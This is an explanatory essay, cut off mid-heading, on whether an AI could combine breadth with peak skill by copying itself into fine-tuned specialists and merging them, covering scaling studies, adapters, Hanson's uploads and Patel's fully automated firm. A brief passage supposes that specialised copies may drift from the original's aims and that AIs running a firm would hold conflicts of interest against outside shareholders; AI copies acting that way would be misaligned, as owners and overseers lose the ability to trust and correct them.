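# Can an AI combine breadth with peak skill by copying itself into specialists?

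## Why is it hard to be both broad and excellent?

A generalist is a person, organism or machine that does many different things, while a specialist does few and usually does them better. Biologists, economists and computer scientists have all studied this tradeoff between breadth and peak performance, in which getting better at one thing means giving something up elsewhere. Some writers argue that an artificial intelligence (AI) could escape the tradeoff because its developers can copy it, train each copy for a different job, and then combine what the copies learned in one model. Whether that works depends on what causes the tradeoff, which differs among animals, people and neural networks.

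### Organisms and people

An organism has one body, and a trait that suits it to one setting can hurt it in another. The common garter snake of western North America eats newts that carry tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks the sodium channels muscles need to fire. Some Californian snakes have a version of the channel with four altered amino acids. Hague, Toledo and colleagues (2018), in *Large-effect mutations generate trade-off between predatory and locomotor ability*, found that this version resists the poison about 260 times as well as the ancestral one. It also responds less readily to electrical signals, and newborn snakes that carried it crawled more slowly down a laboratory racetrack. *Coevolution with toxic prey produces functional trade-offs in sodium channels* reports that the muscles of resistant snakes pull with less force, which is a likely link between the two findings. In the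 Pacific Northwest, where resistance is less extreme, Hague and colleagues found no drawback to the channel mutations, so the trade-off seems to arise only near peak resistance.

Direct costs like this one are "far from universally observed", according to *The problem of mediocre generalists*, a review by Visher and Boots (2020). The review also describes another cause, which operates even when a parasite's abilities on different hosts don't interfere with each other. If a parasite's descendants keep landing in different hosts, selection for any one host acts only part of the time, so useful mutations for that host spread slowly and harmful ones linger. Legros and Koella (2010), in *Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite*, let a parasite evolve either on one of four inbred lines of mosquito or on a mixture or rotation of them. After 13 generations, the specialists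 infected their own line best and other lines worst, and the generalists were intermediate on all four. In *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach*, an experiment on yeast, lineages that moved between environments ended up less fit under copper stress than lineages that had lived only with copper, even though adapting to copper did not visibly reduce fitness in other environments.

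People are limited mostly by time. A surgeon who takes up the violin need not lose any surgical skill, but has less time for everything else. *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* compares human division of labour with ecology, and attributes division of labour, where no law enforces it, to people producing more when they focus entirely on a few tasks. Societies get breadth from having many people, much as bodies get it from many cells and insect colonies from many workers.

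### Three limits on a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the network's outputs improve. Since the weights are stored in a file, copying the file copies the network exactly.

Suppose a developer wants a good Swahili translator. She starts with a base model, a shared starting model already trained on text in hundreds of languages. Each running process of a model, with its own conversation and working memory, is a copy (or instance). She fine-tunes one copy, training it further on Swahili alone, to produce a variant, or specialist. She can then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many translations, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. To give another model the same skill,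 she can use distillation, which trains that model (the student) to imitate the outputs of the Swahili specialist (the teacher).

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured the value of the shared starting point in *ATLAS*, a study with 774 training runs on multilingual text. For a single language, fine-tuning a multilingual base model beat training a model from scratch when the training used less than about 144 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). With more training, the model trained from scratch eventually overtook it, at a point between 144 and 283 billion tokens depending on the language. Longpre and colleagues don't explain why the broader model lost its head start.

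Three separate limits keep one network from excelling at everything: its capacity, its training budget, and interference between tasks. They are easy to confuse because all three lower the network's score.

Capacity is how much information a fixed number of weights can hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. The models levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a billion weights can hold about 450 megabytes. When trained on larger and larger datasets, models memorised until they were full and then began to generalise, storing less about particular examples and more about the patterns behind them.

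The limit may be higher than this. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier studies trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. They taught very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, up to 49,920 random facts, and searched for the narrowest network that could learn every one. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so doubling the facts added a constant amount of width. But these were tiny one-layer networks, and the weight count that grows so slowly excludes the table of numbers that represents each name, a table that did grow with the number of facts. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) arrives at a similar logarithm for the room that extra languages need in a model's internal representations,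 but also documents that real models still get worse as languages are added. Capacity is therefore a real limit, but probably not the most common one.

The training budget is the computing time and examples available to a developer, and every new subject uses some of it. Basareh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li that separates the effect of this budget from the effect of capacity. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per weight, while models trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1, though their weights had room for twice as much. A broad model can therefore do worse than a specialist even with half its own capacity unused, because it was trained on each fact too few times.

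Neural networks face a version of the snake's problem, called interference. All the skills share the same weights, so an adjustment that helps with one task can hurt another. Longpre and colleagues looked for this by training models on two languages in equal parts. If the languages had no effect on each other, a mixed model would need exactly twice as much text as a single-language model to reach the same score in the target language, because half its text is in the other language. Needing more than double indicates interference, and needing less means that the other language helps. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, while Urdu and Pashto had significant interference with every other language in the comparison. Except in pairs that shared a script and family, knowing that one language helped another was little guide to whether the second helped the first.

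The same study fits a formula for what happens as the number of languages grows:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the model's prediction error on a language, K the number of languages, N the number of weights and D the amount of text per language. L∞ is the error that remains however large the model and its training set, and the other letters are fitted constants. The middle term is the error due to limited model size, and the last is the error due to limited data. The exponent φ was 0.11, so more languages require more weights, but not many more. The exponent ψ was −0.04, which means that in large mixtures, training on other languages helped more than it hurt, and each language needed slightly less text of its own. To cover four times as many languages without doing worse on any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large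 and 2.74 times as much text in total, which together take about 3.8 times the computing.

Covering four times as many languages takes 3.8 times the computing, so computing grows almost in proportion to breadth. Most of the increase goes to more training, and a modest part goes to a larger model. Languages are also relatively easy to combine because they describe the same world and often share words and scripts. Tasks with less in common could interfere with each other more.

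### The argument that AI must specialise

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest recent statement that these limits apply to AI. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's best-known AI researcher, co-wrote the paper. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), commonly defined as AI that can do everything a human can, is the wrong goal, partly because humans are not general either. For example, it argues that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

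Their central argument is that a system with finite energy will perform better if it spends that energy on a limited set of tasks than if it spreads it over an unlimited set, because each task's share shrinks towards zero as the set grows. They support this with the No Free Lunch theorem, a 1990s result that they summarise as showing that no single learning method is best for every problem. They also cite the machine-learning evidence on interference, which is also called negative transfer. Their example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers chose its architecture and training for that one task, and it set a new standard of accuracy. They conclude that the AI we use to predict protein shapes should not also be the one that folds our laundry.

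The resource argument is sound against its stated target, an AI that can do literally anything computable. It is much weaker against an AI that does a few thousand useful jobs, because each job would still get some of the budget, and the budget can grow. AlphaFold shows what concentrating resources on one task can achieve, but Goldfeder and colleagues do not compare it with a broad system that had equal resources. They also allow that a generalist might match the protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending each query to a dedicated part of its weights, as many large models already do.

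Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected to the underlying idea in December 2025, after LeCun dismissed general intelligence on a podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports Hassabis's reply that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every computable environment, while a general one, in Hassabis's sense, has an architecture that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He holds that human brains and large AI models are both roughly general in this sense. He also thought it more telling that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

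Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans are neither universal nor general. They write that even if a brain could in principle compute anything, its finite memory, time and attention limit it to a small fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Hassabis grants that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning. The "enough time, memory and data" in his definition roughly correspond to a network's amount of training and its capacity. In his reply, the tradeoff remains, but it comes from limited training and capacity rather than from a defect in the idea of a general learner.

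### What the No Free Lunch theorem covers

The no-free-lunch theorem does not settle whether one system can be both broad and excellent, because it assumes that every possible problem is equally likely. Suppose a learner sees some examples labelled yes or no and must label a new one. Of all the logically possible rules that fit the examples, half give yes for the new case and half give no. If every rule is equally likely, any method of guessing is right half the time. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the exact condition for the corresponding result about search methods. All methods tie only if every problem in the set is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, meaning that any reshuffling of a problem's answers gives another problem in the set. They note that the classes of problem people care about are unlikely to meet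 this condition.

Real problems have structure, and much of it is shared. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure this structure using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Real datasets compress easily, while random data almost never do. The chance that a random string can be produced by a program 20 bits shorter than the string is below one in 500,000. Goldblum and colleagues also found that networks designed for images could still pick up the regularities in tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. They argue that neural networks generally favor simple patterns, which is why one type of network now handles tasks that each used to need its own method.

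David Wolpert, who proved the original theorem, agrees that it does not claim all problems are equally likely. But in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he warns that the real world's non-uniformity does not by itself justify any particular method, because the method has to match the problems that actually occur. The shared preference for simplicity that Goldblum and colleagues describe may be such a match. It would explain why one learner can be good at many things, but not why it should be the best at each.

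In a version of the theorem that does no averaging, every learner has some task on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly. This is closer to what Goldfeder and colleagues need, but it doesn't establish whether a learner that does well on proteins must do badly on laundry. It also applies to learning methods rather than sets of weights, and the same method can train one network on proteins and another on laundry. The case for specialists therefore has to rest on capacity, budget and interference, which have to be measured.

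Goldfeder and colleagues would not object to the two networks. In place of AGI, they propose aiming for an intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks beyond that, measured by how fast it learns. For high-stakes work, they recommend building the strongest available specialists and combining them into larger systems where necessary. Copies of one model, each trained for its own job, would fit that description. But they would have doubts about the copies all starting with the same design and weights. They expect fast adaptation to need a diversity of models, and they reject the idea of a single model or architecture for everything.

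## How would copying get around the tradeoff?

Capacity and interference limit what a single set of weights can do, so one way around them is to use several sets. If each job has its own copy of the model, no copy has to make room for the others' skills, and training one copy cannot damage another. Written out, the argument for copying has five premises:

1. A developer can copy a trained model exactly, skills included.
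2. Training a copy for one job makes it much better at that job and does the original no harm.
3. The developer pays for each speciality once, however many copies go on to use it.
4. The copies can work together cheaply.
5. A single model can take back what the copies learn.

If all five are true, an AI can match a specialist at every job while being as broad as all the specialists together. If only the merging fails, the developer still has the specialists, but no single model with all their skills.

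An AI can certainly be copied, and the original stays on disk unchanged whatever happens to the copy. "How is a specialised copy made, and how much better is it?" covers what a copy gains and forgets by specialising. "Can what the specialists learn be put back into one model?" covers the evidence on merging. Cooperation with little overhead could fail in several ways, which are covered in three sections: "What do bodies and human institutions pay to coordinate specialists?", "How well do teams of AI copies work together?" and "Do specialised copies keep the original's goals?" The shared cost of training is mostly arithmetic, which this section works through below. "What would still limit such a system, and how powerful would it be?" covers the cost of running the copies. "Does copying remove the tradeoff?" covers whether the conclusion holds.

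### Copied people

The argument is older than language models and began with copies of human minds. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) supposed that engineers might learn to scan a brain and run a model of it on a computer before anyone could program an AI with human-level ability. Such an "upload" would act like the person it came from and could copy itself. Hanson pointed out that a copy would need no childhood or professional training, because it would start with everything the original knew.

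In one of Hanson's examples, an upload who practises contract law agrees to be copied whenever the new copy could earn enough to find life worth living. Such copies would multiply until wages fell to the least that any uploaded contract lawyer would accept, and a large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of one person. If no upload knew a trade yet, lenders could pay for one to learn it. Hanson compared this to software, where a company spends heavily on the first copy and earns the money back by selling the rest for more than they cost to make.

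He also saw drawbacks. A large family of copies would think alike, which could hurt them in creative trades. An upload might also become less able to learn new skills after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) expands the scenario to book length. Developers train one emulated mind for a job and then make many exact copies of it, often copying whole teams together, so the copies share the cost of training. Most of the work falls to "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and retire or end by its close. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the economy loses much of what its workers might have learned from their tasks. Because brains remain poorly understood in this scenario, nobody can usefully reorganise an emulated one beyond a limited set of tweaks.

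Kaj Sotala described several advantages of copying minds in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). Raising an American child to 18 cost more than $216,000 at the time, while a copied mind costs only the hardware to run it. Copies with the same goals and no self-interest would not have to police one another, and copies with nearly identical concepts would misunderstand one another less. A mind that had mastered a skill could also pass it to all the others as a self-contained module. Carl Shulman had already imagined "superorganisms" of copies willing to be deleted for the good of the group, though Hanson raised concerns about the drawbacks of sharing values so widely in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias.

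Sotala wrote that skills can be transferred as modules only to the extent that they can be separated from the rest of the mind, and that most of the cooperative advantages depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. Separating skills is difficult in neural networks, because the skills share the same weights and do not come as ready-made modules.

*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) proposed merging two minds by reversing what happens when a human brain is split. Cutting the 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that join the brain's two halves leaves two minds, each with its own knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola suggested building artificial connections between two brains until each mind could recall whatever the other knew. In a lighter version, one mind would receive the other's memories but keep its own way of thinking. They thought that uploads would make merging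 a computing problem instead of a biological one.

They expected that a brain joined to an artificial extension would need at least days, and more likely months or years, to learn what the new signals meant. They also warned that merging might produce preferences that neither mind had before, and they did not work out most of the engineering.

### Patel's automated firm

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), put all five premises together and applied them to AI models. He imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs, once AI can do basically anything a person can. In his example, Google today can find only so many engineers as good as Jeff Dean, one of its most celebrated, but an automated Google could run a million copies of an equally good AI engineer, with the same judgment and tacit knowledge. Since thousands of copies would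 share the cost of training, the firm could afford to give them far deeper expertise than any person has time to acquire, including the equivalent of a PhD in every relevant field and a close knowledge of all the firm's code.

The firm centres on an AI that Patel calls "mega-Sundar", after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It constantly produces specialised copies of itself, sends them out to work, and reabsorbs what they learn. Patel compares this with Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. He expects the firm to have more efficient ways of sharing what the copies learn as well, such as written summaries, direct exchange of the numbers that models compute internally, and precise edits to the weights.

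He makes two especially strong claims. Because the copies would exchange internal states instead of words, he expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He also expects no principal-agent problem, where people hired to serve an organisation serve themselves, because the managers and workers would be copies of one mind.

Patel describes the essay as casual speculation and says he is 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. He also qualifies both claims. He suggests that AIs may do better to keep communicating in discrete symbols, because having to compress a thought is part of what turns information into insight. He says conflicts of interest would get worse in one case, between the AIs that run the firm and know everything about it and the outside shareholders who know almost nothing.

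Specialisation also creates a difficulty inside the firm. Fresh copies of one model have identical internal codes and aims, but specialising a copy means changing its weights. The more a copy changes, the less anyone can assume that its internal states still mean the same thing to the other copies, or that it still has the same aims as the original. The brains in Sotala and Valpola's paper needed months to learn each other's signals. AI specialists would start out much more alike, but they might not stay that way.

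Patel expects specialists to share most of their facts, which need few weights, and to differ mainly in complex skills and tacit knowledge, which seem to need many. He cites Llama-7B, a small model with about 7 billion weights, which he says already knows more about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert. Seven billion weights would take up less than 1% of a trillion-weight model and, at the storage rate that Morris and colleagues measured, hold about 3 gigabytes. A plumbing specialist could therefore have room for some physics, which would help it talk to the physics specialist.

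### What sharing the training saves

Suppose a general education takes 1,000 units of training and each of ten specialities takes another 100. The figures are invented, but they show where the saving comes from.

| Arrangement | General education | Specialities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people, one speciality each | 10 × 1,000 | 10 × 100 | 11,000 |
| Ten copies of one model, one speciality each | 1,000 | 10 × 100 | 2,000 |
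| One model trained on all ten specialities | 1,000 | 10 × 100 | 2,000 |

The copies share one general education, while each of the ten people needs their own. The gap widens with the number of workers. If a firm needs a thousand workers in each speciality, training 10,000 people takes 11 million units, while training the model still takes 2,000. The firm could raise the training in every speciality a hundredfold, from 100 units to 10,000, and the model's total would be 101,000. That is about 10 units per worker, compared with 1,100 for each person, which is why Patel expects the copies to be so deeply trained.

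AI systems already take far more hardware to train than to run as a single copy. *Train once, deploy many* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI, 2025) notes that developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, while one running copy needs only a few dozen. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei describes a future model whose training hardware could then run millions of copies, each able to work independently on an unrelated task.

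Erdil and Besiroglu also derive a formula for the advantage. Let T be the computing spent on training a model and I the computing spent on running it. They assume that twice as many copies do twice as much work, so output is proportional to I. They also assume that developers can trade one kind of computing for the other. If they divide training by some factor x, they can keep output the same by multiplying the running computation by x to the power c. Together, these assumptions give

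$$\text{output} \propto I \cdot T^{c}$$

Epoch AI earlier estimated c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c is 1, a developer who doubles the computing used for both training and running gets four times the output, because there are twice as many copies and each does twice as much. Doubling a human workforce with the same training and tools only doubles the output. Developers can trade computing between training and running only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Assuming that the millionth copy adds as much as the first is reasonable for answering customers' letters, but much less so for having new ideas, where Hanson had already worried about copies that think alike.

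The saving of 9,000 units comes from sharing one general education, so it doesn't show that splitting the specialities among copies helps. One model trained on all ten also needs 2,000 units, as would a person who lived long enough to study them all. Splitting helps only if a single network would suffer from interference or run out of capacity. Suppose interference meant that each speciality took 150 units in a shared network instead of 100. The single model would then need 2,500 units, and splitting would save 500. But subjects can also help each other, as some languages did in Longpre and colleagues' study. If that reduced each speciality to 80 units, the single model would need 1,800, and splitting would take 200 more.

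Merging brings back some of the original limits, because the merged model is again one set of weights that has to hold all ten skills. If the base model lacked the capacity for them, a merged model of the same size will lack it too. Splitting can still help with interference during training, but only if some setting of the weights is good at every subject and the merging method can find it.

Copies can also be useful without specialised weights. Ten identical copies can do ten jobs at the same time, and one model can then train on all their records, much as Tesla's model does. A person would have to work through ten careers one after another to get the experience of all ten.

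### Patel and Sutskever on learning every job

Patel put this idea to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, in a November 2025 podcast interview titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever had said that a superintelligence could start out without knowing every job, more like a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who can go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel concluded that if copies of such a model took every kind of job in the economy, learned them all at once and pooled what they learned, the model would be functionally superintelligent, even if no AI ever improved its own software. He said people can't do the same because they can't merge their minds.

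Sutskever did not dispute the merging. He agreed that deploying such learners widely would probably bring rapid economic growth, but said it was hard to predict how fast the growth would be, partly because the world is big and different parts move at different speeds.

Later in the interview, Sutskever described a different future, in which many companies have powerful AIs and each company occupies a niche. One might be by far the best at litigation. Patel asked whether this contradicted the idea of a human-like learner, which could learn the other niches too. Sutskever replied that it could learn them, but that the leader in a field would have needed a great deal of computing and experience to get there, and others would not want to start from the beginning. Patel answered that a single company could have one copy learn each job. Sutskever called this a valid argument, but said his strong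 intuition was that things would not go that way.

His reply is about competition between companies and leaves most of the technical argument unanswered. In the example above, a newcomer to a speciality has to spend 100 units on training, or 10,000 if the leaders have trained that deeply. That is a reason to stay out of a market where someone else is ahead, but it doesn't suggest that a company that trained for all ten specialities would be worse at any of them. Sutskever's doubts about copying were a stronger objection. Asked what a million copies of himself would achieve, he said that returns would diminish because research needs people who think differently.

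Patel moved somewhat in this direction a month later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. The essay credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with a version of the scheme in which specialised agents do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind model", which distils it in batches. But Patel now expected diminishing returns from experience as well. He thought the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot and the next thousand less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. He also expected rival companies to reproduce any breakthrough quickly.

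All of these scenarios need continual learning, a model's ability to keep acquiring skills after its release. In December 2025, Patel thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Others were more optimistic. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Amodei said there was evidence that the problem was easier than it seems, and his Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In August 2026, Patel was still arguing in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a model that can only leave written notes for its next session will not master a whole job. He compared it to teaching the saxophone to a line of people who have never played, each of whom gets one session and then writes advice for the next.

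A weaker version of the argument does not require continual learning, because developers can specialise the copies before deploying them. Patel objects that most jobs depend on skills and context particular to one workplace. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An engineer could easily train a model to do that, but it would not be worth training one for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the laboratory's next small task.

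### A staff of specialists or one mind

A set of specialised copies would be broad in the same way that a hospital can treat almost any disease, although no doctor in it can. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom drew a related distinction between collective and quality superintelligence. A collective superintelligence is a system of many cooperating intellects, and he thought it especially good at tasks that different members can split up and do in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.

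Collective breadth is enough for a lot of work. If each request falls within one speciality, the system only has to send it to the right copy. Large projects often divide into separate tasks too, so one copy can write a program while another translates its manual.

Composed tasks, which need two or more specialised skills at once, are harder. In Sotala and Valpola's example, a phenomenon in economics may resemble one in physics, but only somebody with a deep knowledge of both fields would notice. An economist and a physicist could find the connection by explaining their fields to each other at length, but neither knows enough about the other's field to see that this would be worth the time.

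The same thing can happen in ordinary work. Suppose a medical specialist writes a leaflet and a Swahili specialist translates it, and the natural Swahili word for a symptom also covers a more dangerous one. The translator does not know that the difference matters, and the medical specialist does not know that the word is ambiguous. Both do good work, but the mistake gets through because neither has a reason to raise the subject. Better communication would not necessarily fix that. If the copies could read each other's internal states, as Patel imagines, one of them might notice the problem, but it would still have to recognise what was relevant in the other's speciality.

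A developer could train a separate copy for every combination of skills, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten specialities make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Even if each new copy started from a finished specialist and had to learn only one more subject, at 100 units each, the pairs would add 4,500 units to the original 2,000, and the groups of three would add another 12,000. A single model with all ten skills would cover every combination, which is the strongest reason to merge the specialists instead of keeping them separate.

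A model with both skills in one set of weights may still fail to combine them. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique, but has a less successful career than a classmate who practised for 100 hours. He said models generalise "dramatically worse than people". A merged model could excel on separate tests of economics and physics and still miss the connection between the two fields.

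## How is a specialised copy made, and how much better is it?

A developer can specialise a copy of a model in four main ways. She can give it instructions, documents, tools and notes. She can train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones. She can fine-tune all the original weights on example answers, or she can train the copy on one kind of task with reinforcement learning.

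| Method | What changes | Storage for each specialist | Cost to run | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, documents, tools, notes | Only what the model reads | Some files | Extra tokens in each request | Delete the files |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights | Roughly 1–10% of the model | Little extra, and many adapters can share one base | Remove the adapter |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | A whole model | A separate model in memory | Go back to the saved original |
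| Reinforcement learning | An adapter or every weight | As for either of the two above | As above | As above |

### Instructions, documents and tools

The developer could make a Swahili medical translator without any training by giving a copy of the model a page of instructions, a glossary and a medical dictionary to search. The copy could also keep notes on earlier jobs. Its weights would be unchanged, so it would be as good as the original at everything else.

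The model must reread this material for each new job. Tool descriptions alone can add tens of thousands of tokens to a request, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, the announcement of a general model released in March 2026. GPT-5.4 can start from a short list of tools and look up a description only when it needs one. In a test on 250 tasks, this cut total token use by 47% without reducing accuracy.

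Instructions and tools also work with any model that can follow them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* describes a plugin for biologists that gives a model research procedures and access to more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools. OpenAI built the plugin alongside a specialised life-sciences model, but its ordinary models can use it too. Written material helps much less with skills that are hard to put into words, which was the point of Patel's saxophone comparison.

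### Adapters

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose one of them, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so it reduces the layer's 4,096 inputs to 16 numbers. B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and expands those 16 numbers back to 4,096. The adapter's rank is 16, and the constant γ sets the strength of the correction. Together, A and B contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as W. However, the adapter can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions, while full fine-tuning can change it in all 4,096.

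If the same proportion held in a model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, the base would take up 14 gigabytes and each adapter about 110 megabytes. Ten specialists would need about 15 gigabytes as adapters sharing one base, and 140 gigabytes as separate models. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from September 2025, notes that one server can keep many adapters in memory and use them at the same time. Training an adapter takes about two-thirds as much computation as full fine-tuning for each pass through the data. It also needs little more hardware than running the model, while full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running it.

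Adapters learn almost as much as full fine-tuning in most practical cases. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the two methods 72 times on data from four business customers. Full fine-tuning did at least as well every time, but the adapters typically achieved 98% of its improvement. The gap was wider in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), where full fine-tuning scored 84.6% at recognising unsafe prompts and LoRA, a type of adapter, scored 82.6%. Some of that gap probably came from the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Lowering the rate raised accuracy on validation data by 3.4 points for LoRA but only 0.2 for full fine-tuning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also describes LoRA as more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning.

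An adapter falls further behind when the data contain more information than it can hold. Thinking Machines estimates that memorising ordinary text takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-16 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, has about 48 million weights. It could hold about 100 million bits at the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. That is more than enough for a few thousand worked examples but could be too little for a billion tokens of text.

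### Full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Full fine-tuning produces a complete new model. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) compares it with using an adapter on a speech-recognition model. The adapter took up about 640 megabytes and got 26.3% of words wrong, while the fully fine-tuned model took up 3.1 gigabytes and got 25.6% wrong. The fully fine-tuned model was also trained on about twice as many hours of speech, so the small difference in accuracy may not be due to the method.

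In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, usually written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own scored attempts, so the developer needs a reliable grader and enough computing power to generate many attempts. Both are easier to arrange for mathematics, where a program can check the answer, than for writing a medical leaflet.

A score carries very little information, so a small adapter has enough room for what a model learns from scores. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt gives one bit, the training supplied only about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights. In these experiments, rank-1 adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning did. Adapters also change the model less. In a comparison of reinforcement-learning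 runs, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that LoRA adapters moved the weights about a seventh as far as full training did and left the input and output layers unchanged.

### Specialists inside one model

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which already have a form of specialisation built in. Some of their layers consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router selects a few of them for each token. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its weights for every token.

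O'Neill and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts model with 30.5 billion weights and 128 experts. Only eight experts run at a time, so the model uses 3.3 billion weights per token. After fine-tuning, it performed about as well as a dense model with 8.5 billion weights. Mixture-of-experts therefore gives a developer more capacity for the same computation per token, but each weight contributes less than in a dense model, and the computer's memory still has to hold all 30.5 billion.

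The word "expert" is misleading, because these blocks need not correspond to subjects such as law or chemistry. The router and the experts learn together, and developers don't usually assign them subjects. How far the experts in large models specialise is still an open question, and *DBES* (2026) offers a benchmark for measuring it. The experts also share the model's other layers, where training for one task can still interfere with another.

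### What five specialists gained and lost

In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) made five specialists from a mixture-of-experts model that can read text and images. They tested the specialists on 19 benchmarks in five domains: science and mathematics; general questions about pictures; documents and charts; finding the right item on a computer screen; and the spatial understanding that a robot needs. Scores run from 0 to 100, and bold marks each specialist's own domain.

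| Model | Science and maths | Pictures | Documents | Screens | Robotics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.3 | 58.2 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 51.0 | 58.1 |
| Science specialist | **72.9** | 62.0 | 77.5 | 15.9 | 51.5 | 56.0 |
| Picture specialist | 63.1 | **66.4** | 56.6 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Document specialist | 71.5 | 61.3 | **79.6** | 76.1 | 53.3 | 68.4 |
| Screen specialist | 67.7 | 60.9 | 76.3 | **79.7** | 53.1 | 67.5 |
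| Robotics specialist | 50.6 | 58.4 | 72.1 | 60.0 | **56.0** | 59.4 |

Each specialist is the best of the five in its own domain. Gains over the base model range from 5 points in robotics to 28 on screens, where the base model was weak.

The science, picture and robotics specialists were each trained only on their own domain, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Each scored below the base model in exactly one other domain: the science specialist by 35 points on screens, the picture specialist by 15 on documents, and the robotics specialist by 8 in science. In the other nine cases they matched the base model or beat it, sometimes by a lot.

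The document and screen specialists are better than the base model in every domain. Chang and colleagues first fine-tuned both on a mixture of domains, then trained each with reinforcement learning in a single domain. The document specialist scores only 1.4 points below the science specialist in science, and at most 5.1 points below the best specialist in any domain. A single broad model could therefore get most of the benefit of extra training, and specialising added the last few points.

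Chang and colleagues also trained one model on pooled data from many domains. It scored 2 to 8 points below the specialists in their own domains. The specialists also had reinforcement learning, which the pooled model did not, so some of the gap may come from that extra training rather than from interference between domains.

### How much a specialist has to forget

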